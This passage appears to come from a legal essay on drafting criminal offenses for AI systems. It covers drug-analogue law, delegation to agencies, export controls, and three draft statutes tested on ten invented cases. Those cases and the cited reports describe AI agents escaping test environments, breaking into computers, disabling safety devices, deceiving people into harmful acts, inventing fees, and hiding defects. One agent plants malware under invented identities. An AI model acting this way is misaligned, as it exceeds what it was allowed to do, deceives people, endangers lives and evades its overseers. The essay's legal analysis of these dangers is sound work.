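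Gorsuch (2015), then an appeals judge, raised the best-known doubts about the act in *United States v. Makkar*. Two Oklahoma shopkeepers had offered to let state officers test their incense and to stop selling it until the results came back. The trial judge kept this offer from the jury and told jurors that they could infer a similar chemical structure from a similar effect. Gorsuch held that both rulings were wrong. He noted that Tylenol and aspirin have similar effects, but most scientists put them in different chemical groups. He compared the act with the clause the Supreme Court struck down in *Johnson v. United States*, since both extend a list to unnamed things that resemble those on it, and wondered whether courts would wade into an "analytical swamp".

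Appeals courts have not followed him that far. The Eighth Circuit, in an opinion on FindLaw, refused to apply *Johnson* to the Analogue Act, and the Second Circuit has rejected a challenge to the phrase "substantially similar" itself. Analogue Act cases differ fairly clearly from *Johnson*, because jurors compare one real substance with one listed substance, whereas the judge in Johnson's case had to imagine a typical crime.

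### Similarity between AI systems

Chemical structure is a useful guide because it often predicts effect, but the structure of an AI model predicts much less. Two models with the same architecture can have completely different abilities because they were trained on different data. Removing a model's refusals may change its weights only slightly but its behavior a great deal. An offense covering systems "substantially similar in structure" to a listed one would therefore invite the same kind of dispute as in *Forbes*, where experts disagreed about the method of comparison.

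It is better to define covered systems by their descent from a listed system. A statute could cover "any system made by further training, compressing or combining a listed system, or by training on its outputs". Whether someone did that is a definite fact that investigators can often establish from logs or by comparing weights. The government has used a similar approach for drugs. In 2018 it temporarily listed fentanyl-related substances as a class, defined by particular changes to the fentanyl molecule, and Congress made the listing permanent in 2025. But a descent test misses a system trained from scratch to do the same harm.

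A statute could instead define similarity by capability. Suppose a listed model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions on making a nerve agent, and a new model answers 76. Jurors could disagree about whether 76 is "substantially similar" to 80. If the statute covers any system that scores at least 90 percent as high as the listed model, the threshold is 72 and the new model is covered. Scores still depend on how hard testers try to get correct answers from the model and what tools they give it, so the statute or a regulation must specify the testing procedure.

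An offense could require both descent from a listed model and capability, much as the Analogue Act combines structure and effect. This would protect a student who fine-tunes a listed model into a harmless one. For the most dangerous systems, a drafter might require only one of the two, along with proof that the defendant knew the relevant fact.

### Lists that an agency can change

An agency can name new drugs or systems one at a time, which gives better notice than a similarity clause. Ordinary drug listing used to take six months to a year, so in 1984 Congress let the Attorney General list a drug temporarily when this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General had to consider the pattern and extent of abuse and the risk to public health, and publish 30 days' notice. The listing initially lasted a year and could be extended by six months.

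Daniel and Lyrissa Touby, charged with making a drug called Euphoria, argued that Congress had violated the nondelegation doctrine by handing its lawmaking power to the executive. Under that doctrine, Congress may let an agency fill in a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the temporary listing power. It did not decide whether crimes call for more specific guidance than other rules, because the limits on temporary listing were specific enough either way. It also read the statute to let a defendant challenge the listing at trial.

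Congress let agencies define criminal conduct before drug schedules existed. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911) the Court upheld charges against shepherds who grazed sheep in a forest reserve without the permit that the Secretary of Agriculture required. Congress had made it a crime to violate the Secretary's rules and had set the penalty itself. According to *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, the Court has struck down statutes for delegating too much legislative power only twice, both times in 1935. Both statutes made it a crime to violate what the president ordered or approved, one on oil shipments and the other on industry codes of "fair competition".

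In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), four justices voted to uphold a law that let the Attorney General decide how registration duties applied to sex offenders convicted before the law passed. Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote but said he was willing to reconsider the Court's test for when Congress may delegate its power. Justice Gorsuch and two colleagues dissented. Six years later, a 6–3 majority upheld a telephone-subsidy program under the same test, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*. But Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that both Justice Kavanaugh's concurrence and Gorsuch's dissent would demand firmer limits where Congress delegates greater power. The power to decide what conduct can send people to prison is an obvious candidate for those limits.

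Gregory Pheasant's case challenged Congress's power to let an agency define crimes. Prosecutors charged him under an Interior Department regulation with driving an off-road vehicle on federal land at night without a taillight. The statute lets the department write rules for the "management, use, and protection" of public lands and punishes willful violations by up to a year in prison. The trial judge held this an unlawful delegation, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in *United States v. Pheasant* (Miller, 2025). JD Supra's *The White Collar Appeal* explains that the panel thought Supreme Court cases left open whether crimes require a stricter test, but applied the ordinary one. A dissent from the denial of rehearing (Ninth Circuit, 2025) argued that Congress must at least define both the criminal act and the penalty. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on December 7, 2026, and Justice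 Gorsuch expressed regret (Naham, 2026, *Gorsuch alarmed by 'shift' in 'criminal lawmaking' power to presidency, expresses 'regret'*).

The lenient test for delegating power to agencies governs for now, but at least three justices would tighten it. A drafter can prepare by writing the act, the mental element and the sentence into the statute, and leaving the agency only a question of fact. For example, a statute could make it a crime to knowingly distribute a listed AI system, and let the agency list a system only after published tests show that it gives an untrained person a working method for making a chemical weapon. Even Justice Gorsuch, dissenting in *Gundy*, accepted that Congress may make a rule depend on facts the executive finds. A statute that let the agency list any system that "poses unacceptable risks" would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

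State constitutions can limit delegation more strictly than the federal Constitution does. In *State v. Gallion* (1977), Utah's supreme court held that the legislature could not let the state attorney general add drugs to the criminal schedules.

### Export thresholds for chips and models

The United States already uses a changeable list with prison terms behind it for AI hardware. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which technologies need an export license, and a willful violation can bring 20 years in prison. In October 2022 the department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, using two measurements. One was processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The other was how fast the chip exchanged data with other chips. The rule covered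 a chip that reached both 4,800 for performance and 600 gigabytes per second for data. Nvidia's A100 had a performance score of

312 × 16 = 4,992

and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a license. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same performance but exchanged data at 400. In October 2023 the department dropped the data test, and the A800 needed a license too.

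The gap lasted about a year, and the department closed it without asking Congress. Congress had also exempted these rules from the usual public comment requirement, so the department can issue them faster, but companies get less warning. The executive can remove items from the list as easily as it adds them. In January 2025 the department extended licensing requirements to the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In May, days before companies had to comply, the next administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

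The department's number works tolerably here because the crime is exporting without permission. A seller can measure the chip and apply for a license, and the word "willful" generally protects people who did not know their conduct was unlawful. Like any computing-power threshold, the number would work badly as the definition of a harm.

### A ban on purposes, with schedules behind it

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a general ban with updatable lists. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The lists, three schedules of named chemicals, mainly determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check.

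In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent on a former Russian spy. No Novichok agent was then on the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty's members added two families of Novichoks in 2019, effective June 2020. The attack was still prohibited when it happened, because the ban depends on the purpose for which a chemical is used. The schedules can therefore fall out of date without leaving a gap in the prohibition.

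An AI statute could forbid using or supplying any AI system in order to cause mass casualties, and let an agency keep a schedule of systems whose developers must test, report or obtain a license. The ban would cover new systems as soon as they appeared. It would not cover a developer who releases a dangerous general-purpose model for profit, because that purpose is lawful. A separate offense would have to cover recklessness.

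Congress copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's broad definition of a chemical weapon into federal criminal law, and prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond. She had spread irritating chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Bond had not used a "chemical weapon". According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court feared turning a law about war and terrorism into a "massive federal anti-poisoning regime" that displaced the states. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the definition plainly covered Bond's conduct but would have held that the statute exceeded Congress's power as applied to her.

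In *Kramer*, the Eighth Circuit followed the statutory definition of "computer" even for a basic phone, but in *Bond* the majority let the ordinary meaning of the defined term limit its definition. If Congress made it a crime to use an "AI weapon" and defined the term as any AI system capable of causing injury, a court might well find that the crime did not cover a man who used a chatbot to plan one assault on a neighbor. Congress would have to say clearly that it meant to cover such local crimes, and it rarely needs to cover them because the states already punish them. A state legislature would not face this federalism objection, though its courts could still read the offense narrowly because of an alarming label.

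### Review dates and sunsets

A sunset is a date on which a statute expires unless the legislature renews it. The federal ban on guns that metal detectors cannot find dates from 1988 and has had an expiration date from the start. Congress has renewed it several times, most recently in 2024. By the 2013 renewal, people could make plastic guns on 3D printers, and some senators wanted to require metal parts that a user could not remove, but Congress extended the text unchanged. A sunset can force a vote, but legislators may use that vote only to avoid a lapse.

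A sunset clause may let a law lapse without the legislature deciding that it was wrong. The 1994 federal ban on certain semiautomatic rifles expired after ten years because Congress did not renew it. Expiry may be acceptable for an AI offense whose definition is likely to age, but it would be reckless for a crime of helping people make biological weapons. A mandatory review is safer for that crime. The statute could require a named body to report every two years on prosecutions, on acquittals that resulted from a definition, and on harms that no existing offense covered.

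No constitutional rule prevents a legislature from ending its own statute, so the legal risk is to unfinished cases. A federal statute preserves penalties for crimes committed before a temporary law expired. Not all states have an equivalent, so a drafter should add a sentence that preserves pending prosecutions.

### Official guidance and safe harbors

Guidance on how officials read a law improves notice only if people can rely on it, and the Constitution gives them some protection when they do. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Supreme Court reversed convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer a state commission's questions after its chairman told them they had that right. If the responsible agency told a developer in writing that a release was lawful, the developer would have a similar defense, at least until the agency withdrew the advice. Advice from an official with no authority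 over the offense gives much less protection.

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the law against bribing foreign officials, includes a formal process for asking in advance whether conduct is legal. A company can describe a planned transaction to the Justice Department, which has 30 days to answer. A favorable opinion creates a presumption that the conduct is lawful, which prosecutors can rebut. An AI statute could let a developer submit its test results and release plan in the same way. In *Hoffman Estates*, the drug-pipe case, the Supreme Court counted a business's ability to ask for clarification as one reason to tolerate less precise wording. Asking can also help show innocent intent. In *Makkar*, Gorsuch could hardly imagine better evidence of an innocent mind than the shopkeepers' offer to have the incense tested.

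A safe harbor goes further than guidance because the statute protects anyone who meets stated conditions. Texas's 2025 AI law, which carries civil penalties, gives a defense to companies that substantially comply with the most recent version of a federal risk-management profile for generative AI. This keeps the defense current, but it lets a federal agency change Texas law by publishing a new edition. If a criminal statute did the same, a stricter edition would make more conduct punishable, so the legislature would still be delegating to the agency. Protecting compliance with any edition published in the two years before an AI system's release would reduce that problem.

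### An agency's reading after *Loper Bright*

An agency cannot widen a crime by issuing guidance. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide which reading is best. The Court had already written in *Abramski v. United States* (2014) that interpreting criminal laws is a job for courts. If Congress bans "dangerous AI agents" and the Justice Department announces that the term covers shopping assistants, a judge may consider the announcement but need not follow it.

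*Loper Bright* still leaves agencies a role where Congress expressly assigns one. If a statute covers "autonomous systems, as the Secretary defines them by regulation", the judge checks whether the Secretary stayed within the power Congress gave. Drafters who want an agency to keep a term current should therefore expressly give it that power in the statute, within the limits of the nondelegation doctrine.

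*Beaird v. United States* concerns an agency's notes on its own rules. Kendrick Beaird pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon. The federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if the gun can take a "large capacity magazine", which the Sentencing Commission's commentary defines as one that holds more than 15 rounds. Beaird's magazine held 17, which he calls an ordinary size. Under *Stinson v. United States* (1993), judges must follow the commentary unless it conflicts with the guideline. In 2019, however, the Supreme Court narrowed deference to agencies' readings of their own rules. *Lenity After Loper Bright* (2026), by Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a group that favors limits on agencies, argues that courts should apply lenity to such doubts. The government's lawyers also want the sentence set aside (Sauer, Duva and colleagues, *Brief for the United States Supporting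 Vacatur*, 2026).

At argument in October 2026, Gorsuch warned that upholding deference would leave "a pretty big hole" in *Loper Bright*. Chief Justice Roberts answered that the commission belongs to the judicial branch and gives only nonbinding advice, according to Balls & Strikes' *Neil Seems Gorsuch Distressed That No One Wants To Overhaul Criminal Sentencing* (2026). Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* also describes the Court as skeptical of Beaird's position. The Court appears not to have ruled as of December 2026. However it rules, an agency that lists AI systems should put its thresholds in the regulation itself, where a ruling against commentary could not affect them.

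### Why changes apply only to later conduct

The ban on ex post facto laws, the principle behind *Bouie*, prevents a new law from criminalizing past conduct or increasing the punishment for it. The ban also applies when an agency makes the change. The government added XLR-11 to Schedule I in May 2013, after the conduct for which it charged Galecki and Ritchie, so prosecutors had to prove that the drug was already an analogue at the time. In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court applied the ban even to advisory sentencing guidelines. The sentencing judge had used an edition issued after the offense, which raised the recommended range from 30–37 months to 70–87.

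For AI systems, the effect of a new listing depends on how the developer distributes the model. If an agency lists a model in June, a company that keeps running it for customers in July commits a new act, so it can be guilty. A company that published the weights in May has already finished its act, so no later listing can make the publication a crime. People who keep downloaded copies could be guilty of possession if the statute forbids it, but they need time to learn of the listing and delete the files. When the firearms agency reclassified bump stocks, it gave owners about 90 days to destroy or surrender them.

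A similarity clause avoids this delay because the prohibition already exists when the new system appears. However, the developer must judge whether the system is similar enough to be covered before any official has done so.

| Device | Speed | Notice | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity clause | Immediate | Weak near the edge, better with a fixed test | Vagueness, especially if experts disagree about the method |
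| Agency list | Weeks to months | Strong once the agency publishes the entry | Delegation, with a stricter test for crimes still possible |
| Purpose-based ban with schedules | Immediate for the ban, months or years for the schedules | Strong for deliberate offenders | A court may read a broad ban down, as in *Bond* |
| Sunset or review date | Years | Strong while the text stays the same | Accidental lapse, and lost cases if nothing preserves them |
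| Guidance or safe harbor | Days to months | Strong for people who ask or comply | Courts may reject the agency's reading, and the state may be unable to punish those who relied on it |

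## Three drafts of one offense, tested on the same cases

Before an offense is enacted, a drafter can test its wording by applying it to invented cases and seeing who would be convicted. The three drafts here are illustrations that no legislature has proposed. All three target the same wrong, releasing or running an AI agent that causes serious harm.

### The drafts

Draft A relies on one broad phrase:

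> A person who uses artificial intelligence in a manner that creates an unreasonable risk to others is guilty of a felony.

A recent Florida proposal is similarly loose. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general wants criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems have "participated in criminal activity". The proposal could cover any business that owns, controls or distributes the system, and his office did not release the full text. Its reach would depend largely on how courts read "participated". In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court unanimously refused to hold social-media companies liable for aiding a terrorist group that had merely used their platforms. It required intentional participation in a specific act. If courts read "participated" that way, the proposal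 would add little to accomplice law.

Draft B uses a technical threshold:

> A person is guilty of a felony if the person releases or runs a large language model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, and by doing so recklessly causes death, serious bodily injury or a total loss of $1,000,000 or more.

The AI Kill Switch Act, the pending House bill on shutting down dangerous systems, measures size in money instead. According to Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare*, it targets firms with $500 million in revenue or models that used $100 million of computing power. As computing gets cheaper, Draft B would cover more developers, while a model of a given size could fall below the bill's $100 million threshold.

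Draft C names no architecture and spells out the rest:

> (a) A person is guilty of a felony if:
>
> (1) the person releases or runs an autonomous system;
>
> (2) the system enters a computer without permission of any kind, deletes or alters another person's data, obtains money or property by deception, or disables a safety device;
>
> (3) that act causes death, serious bodily injury or a total loss of $1,000,000 or more; and
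>
> (4) the person was reckless about whether the system would do such an act and cause such harm.
>
> (b) This section does not apply to authorized testing.
>
> (c) "Autonomous system" means a system that carries out a task without step-by-step human direction.

The words "without permission of any kind" avoid the dispute over an insider's purpose in *Van Buren*. The risk must come from a particular system on a particular occasion rather than a typical system, which avoids the problem in *Johnson v. United States*. Drafts B and C have the same harm and mental element, so any difference between their results comes from the description of the machine, the list of acts or the exemption.

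The dollar figure is a policy choice. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a proposal that would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. That threshold may suit a power to stop a model, but a crime that used it would cover none of the ten cases that follow.

### Ten cases

Each case has one defendant, and the harm is large enough for Drafts B and C.

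1. **Spreadsheet macro.** An accountant writes a macro, a short program inside a spreadsheet, to tidy a client's records. It deletes live entries in a trial run. She runs it anyway and destroys records that cost $1.2 million to rebuild.
2. **Small efficient model.** A start-up's purchasing agent uses a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. In tests, the agent broke into suppliers' computers. The start-up sells it anyway, and it breaks into a hospital's computer and cancels a drug order. A patient dies.
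3. **Not a neural network.** Some years from now, a warehouse firm runs a planner that works by logical search. The firm has seen it switch off the emergency stops on cranes to save time and leaves it running. A crane crushes a worker.
4. **Altered open-weight model.** A developer tests a large model carefully and publishes its weights. A stranger removes its refusals and uses it to swindle people out of $5 million. The defendant is the developer.
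5. **Test escape.** An AI company's large model has twice escaped from its test environment. The company runs a third test without fixing the weakness, and the model deletes another firm's customer data, a loss of $3 million.
6. **Agent that hires people.** A landlord asks an agent built on a small model to reduce complaints. It pays a handyman to disconnect the smoke alarms, telling him that new ones are coming. The landlord had seen it do this in another building. A tenant dies in a fire.
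7. **Security researcher.** A hospital asks a researcher in writing to test whether an agent built on a large model can break into its network. She warns that the test could damage data. The agent deletes billing records worth $1.5 million.
8. **Chatbot that only talks.** A man asks a large chatbot when a shopping center is busiest, then attacks it. The center's own website gave the same answer. The defendant is the company behind the chatbot.
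9. **Ordinary user.** A retired teacher asks a popular assistant, built on a large model, to sell her car. Without her knowledge, it hides a brake fault from the buyer, who dies in a crash.
10. **A million small thefts.** A firm's billing agent, built on a small model, invents fees. The firm notices but leaves it running. The agent takes $5 from each of a million customers.

The defendants in the cases of the small model, the planner, the test escape, the hired handyman and the small thefts should be convicted under Draft A, B or C, because all of them saw the danger and went ahead. The accountant should go free, because she chose every step her macro took, and the same carelessness with a delete key would normally lead to a civil suit rather than a prosecution. The stranger who altered the open-weight model has already committed fraud. A reader who disagrees with any of these judgments can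 change the answer and recount.

### The verdicts

"Unclear" means that a competent lawyer could argue either way. It counts as a mistake whether or not the defendant should be convicted, because a guilty defendant may go free through lenity and an innocent one may be charged and plead guilty to avoid a trial. Mistakes are in bold.

| Case | Right answer | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
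| Spreadsheet macro | Not guilty | **Unclear** | Not guilty | **Guilty** |
| Small efficient model | Guilty | Guilty | **Not guilty** | Guilty |
| Not a neural network | Guilty | Guilty | **Not guilty** | Guilty |
| Altered open-weight model | Not guilty | **Unclear** | **Unclear** | **Unclear** |
| Test escape | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | **Unclear** |
| Agent that hires people | Guilty | Guilty | **Not guilty** | **Unclear** |
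| Security researcher | Not guilty | **Unclear** | **Unclear** | Not guilty |
| Chatbot that only talks | Not guilty | **Unclear** | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Ordinary user | Not guilty | **Unclear** | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| A million small thefts | Guilty | Guilty | **Not guilty** | Guilty |
| Wrong inclusions | | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong omissions | | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Draft A's score assumes that courts enforce it. If a court struck it down as vague, nobody could be convicted under it, and five wrong omissions would replace its five wrong inclusions. Courts might not strike it down, since in *Nash v. United States* (1913) the Supreme Court upheld a criminal antitrust law under which guilt depended on whether conduct was unreasonable. But Draft A also fails to specify what harm must be at risk or what the defendant must have known.

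Draft B gets the most cases wrong, although its text is the most exact. Its definition of the machine causes every wrong omission. It wrongly includes other cases because it has no exemption for the researcher and leaves open whether the developer of an open-weight model is reckless in publishing the model when strangers may remove its safeguards.

The totals count all ten equally, though the cases are not equally common. More than a billion people use AI systems, so the ordinary user's case represents far more people than the others. Draft A's mistake on that case is therefore worse than any single mistake in Draft C.

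### Five checks

Anyone can repeat this exercise on a real bill. Five checks find most of the mistakes in the table.

One way to test a draft is to replace the machine in a case with an older one, a newer one and a human employee, keeping the other facts the same. If the verdict changes but the wrong is the same, the wording depends too much on the machine. Under Draft B, replacing the large model in the test-escape case with a small one changes the conviction to an acquittal. If an employee had hired the handyman, hardly anyone would doubt that the employee was responsible for the missing alarms, which shows the weakness in Draft C's verb "disables".

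Another is to go through the elements and find the most sympathetic person who meets all of them. Under Draft A, that could be the retired teacher, and under Draft C, it is the accountant. A prosecutor's promise not to charge such people should not count as a limit. In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), as the Congressional Research Service recounts, the government argued that a bribery law would not cover "innocuous" thank-you gifts to local officials. The justices answered that this drew no clear line, and they read the law to exclude thank-you gifts altogether.

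Writing the jury instruction shows what the prosecution would actually have to prove. Each element becomes a question. Draft C produces six:

1. Did the defendant release or run the system?
2. Did the system carry out a task without step-by-step human direction?
3. Did it do one of the four listed acts?
4. Would the death, injury or loss have been avoided without that act?
5. Did the defendant know of a substantial risk that the system would do such an act and cause such harm?
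6. Was it unjustifiable to go ahead?

Evidence can answer all of these questions except the last, which calls for the jurors' judgment. The exemption needs an instruction too, and trying to write one reveals that Draft C does not specify who must authorize a test. Draft A's instruction is little more than the question "Did the defendant use artificial intelligence in a way that created an unreasonable risk?", which two jurors could answer differently even if they agreed on every fact.

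A drafter should also take the narrowest plausible reading of each word and see who would escape conviction under it. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. He later disputed the bill, telling federal officials that he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of one of the loans. The law punished a "false" statement, and the Supreme Court held that this word does not cover a statement that is misleading but true. If Draft C used "by false statements" instead of "by deception", it would not cover a billing agent that misled customers with accurate figures. Under a narrow reading of "disables a safety device", the landlord could argue that the handyman disconnected the alarms.

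The remaining check is what a police officer could charge on the first day, before any expert has examined the system. Under Draft A, the officer needs only a person, an AI system and a suspicion that something is wrong. Under Draft C, the officer needs a death, an injury or a very large financial loss, and some sign that the system did one of the listed acts. Recklessness is hard to see that early, so protection from arrest depends mostly on the other elements.

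### Repairing Draft C

Draft C fails in four cases, and a few added words can repair each of them. The new version reads:

> (a) A person is guilty of a felony if:
>
> (1) the person releases or runs an autonomous system;
>
> (2) the system does any of the following, or pays, instructs or deceives another person into doing it: entering a computer without permission of any kind, deleting or altering data without the consent of its owner, obtaining money or property by deception, or disabling a safety device;
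>
> (3) that act causes death, serious bodily injury or a total loss of $1,000,000 or more; and
>
> (4) the person was reckless about whether such an act and such harm would follow.
>
> (b) A person who released a system is not guilty on the basis of an act that the system would not have done without another person's alterations to it.
>
> (c) "Autonomous system" means a system that selects its own actions in response to what it encounters, instead of following a sequence that a person fixed in advance.

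The new definition excludes the accountant's macro and still covers the warehouse planner. But the prosecution must now prove facts about how the system works, which may require an expert and the system's logs. The definition also excludes a destructive program whose author fixed every step. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already punishes people who use such a program to damage computers intentionally, but not most people who cause the damage recklessly.

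"Pays, instructs or deceives" settles the landlord's case and also covers systems that give instructions to skilled people. Suppose a factory's maintenance agent tells an experienced engineer to bypass a machine guard, and he does so against his judgment and loses a hand. Courts often treat another person's free and informed choice as breaking the chain of causation, so it is uncertain whether the factory would be convicted.

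The exemption for authorized testing was the most serious mistake, because it could excuse the conduct that did most to prompt calls for a new offense. The escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened during the companies' own evaluations (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*). In August, Britain's AI safety institute and OpenAI disclosed more escapes. One agent invented identities to plant malware, and another broke into a real website (Constantin 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). A company that authorizes its own test could claim Draft C's exemption for whatever the agent does outside the test.

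The repaired draft drops the exemption and writes the owner's consent into the definitions of two listed acts. The hospital's researcher is still safe, because the hospital allowed the entry and owned the data. But hospitals often store records on rented computers. If her agent deletes data belonging to another customer of the same cloud company, the hospital's letter does not help her, and she has to argue that she was not reckless. Testers will need to find out who owns the computers and data before they start, which will be expensive for small testers.

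The rule on altered models protects the developer and involves the largest policy choice. Outsiders can often get around a published model's safeguards without altering the model. 葉 reports that the British security firm Mindgard got Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that such models strengthen defenses and make AI more transparent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that argument.

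Under the repaired draft, a developer is not guilty for publishing a model, even knowing that a stranger could adapt it to commit burglary within an hour. The Wyoming Legislature made a similar choice for civil suits in its 2026 act, under which a developer owes no damages when someone else uses the system intending harm, unless the developer knew or intended that the system's primary purpose would be illegal. Exempting the developer is defensible for thefts, but much less so for a model that could help kill thousands. A legislature worried about such models should write a separate offense for them.

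The repaired draft gives the right answer in all ten cases, but the repairs were written to fit those cases, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. On four new cases (the self-written destructive program, the factory engineer, the rented computers and the hasty publisher), it produces two acquittals that many people would dislike and two unclear results. Those cases were chosen to expose its weaknesses, so they do not measure how often it would fail. A drafter can get a fairer test by asking a defense lawyer and a prosecutor to write cases without seeing the repairs.

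### If a court strikes down one part

When a court finds one part of a statute unconstitutional, it must decide whether the rest survives, a question called severability. Killion (2022) explains in *Understanding Federal Legislation*, written for the Congressional Research Service, that the court keeps the remaining provisions if they can work on their own, unless Congress clearly would not have enacted them alone.

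A severability clause tells courts to keep the rest of a statute if part of it is invalid, and it creates a presumption in favor of doing so. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the challenger dismissed such a clause as boilerplate in an 848-page statute. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that "boilerplate is boilerplate for a reason". The lack of a clause does not create the opposite presumption. But in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down an entire federal sports betting law that had no severability clause. Without the invalid parts, the law would have banned private betting only in states that had chosen to authorize it, and the justices doubted that Congress would have wanted that.

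A severability clause could not save Draft A, which has only one operative sentence. Draft C lists four acts, so if a court held that "obtains money or property by deception" covered too much protected speech, the other three could stand.

Severing an exemption is more dangerous, because it makes the crime broader. *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020) concerned a ban on automated calls to cell phones, from which Congress had later exempted calls to collect debts owed to the government. The Court held that the exemption favored one kind of speech and severed it, which extended the ban to calls that Congress had chosen to allow. If a court severed a testing exemption, testers could face a felony charge that the legislature never intended. The repaired draft avoids this danger for computer tests because lack of consent is part of the offense itself. A drafter who prefers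 a separate exemption can add an inseverability clause, which provides that if the exemption is struck down, the offense is too.

States differ in their use of severability clauses. *Severability clause*, a section of the drafting manual in the Pennsylvania Code, advises that such a clause "is not necessary and should not be used", because a general state law already makes every statute severable. The manual still supplies model wording, which protects a law's other "applications" as well as its other provisions. Protecting applications matters most for a criminal statute, because a court can then forbid one kind of prosecution and allow the rest. Statutes may need this protection often. *Facial Challenges, Saving Constructions, and Statutory Severability*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that facial challenges are common, although the Supreme Court long maintained otherwise.

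### What the official guides advise

The lawyers who draft bills for the U.S. House of Representatives publish their own advice. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) starts with the problem to be solved and warns that legislation is sometimes the wrong answer because a policy is too hard to state specifically enough. A legislator who cannot get beyond "unreasonable risk" is in that position. For everyone else, the guide lists questions to settle before drafting. Two of them matter especially for an AI offense:

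- **Whom does it cover?** The guide asks whether a rule for individuals also applies to corporations. Most defendants under Draft C would be companies, so a legislature should check that its code defines "person" to include them.
- **Who enforces it?** According to 葉, the AI Agent Accountability Act would let state attorneys general prosecute as well as the U.S. Attorney General. That adds many officials who might read a loose phrase in different ways.

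Some of the guide's conventions prevent mistakes that a defense lawyer could exploit. A definition that uses "means" is complete, while one that uses "includes" leaves room for more. Draft C uses "means" because an open-ended definition in a criminal statute invites a vagueness challenge. The guide also prefers the singular. "Drivers may not run red lights" leaves room to argue that one driver at one light has not broken the rule, and "a person who runs autonomous systems that cause deaths" would have the same flaw. Federal law generally reads the plural to include the singular, but a defendant should not need to know that rule to understand a felony statute.

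The guide also explains that new text added to an existing statute takes on that statute's definitions. If Congress put Draft C into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, "loss" would have that Act's meaning, which concerns the cost of harm to computers. The firm that took $5 from each of a million customers could then argue that it had caused no loss. The drafter would have to redefine the word for the new offense or place the offense elsewhere.

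Official advice on purposes and findings conflicts with some academic advice. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel discourages statements of purpose that merely summarize a bill, because courts may give unexpected weight to any difference between the summary and the operative text. It also considers findings usually unnecessary. Under Finnegan's technology canon, however, judges would consult findings when applying an old statute to a new technology. A short finding that describes the harm and names no product would serve both aims. For a federal offense, it could also help show that Congress has the power to act.

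The Congressional Research Service suggests that, if Congress disagrees with how the Court has read a criminal statute, it define ambiguous terms and state the mental element expressly. It also notes that precise wording helps courts follow Congress's intent. Draft C defines ambiguous terms and expressly states a mental element, which applies to the system's act as well as the harm.

*Achieving technological neutrality in the drafting of legislation*, a set of slides for legislative drafters, recommends using general terms, describing outcomes instead of processes, and leaving the names of technologies to regulations. Its examples mostly concern replacing paper with electronic documents, where a mistake leads to a delay or a filing fee. The advice on outcomes works well for crimes and is why Draft C describes deaths and losses. But the terms of a criminal offense have to be much less general,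 roughly specific enough that a drafter can still write the questions the jury must answer.
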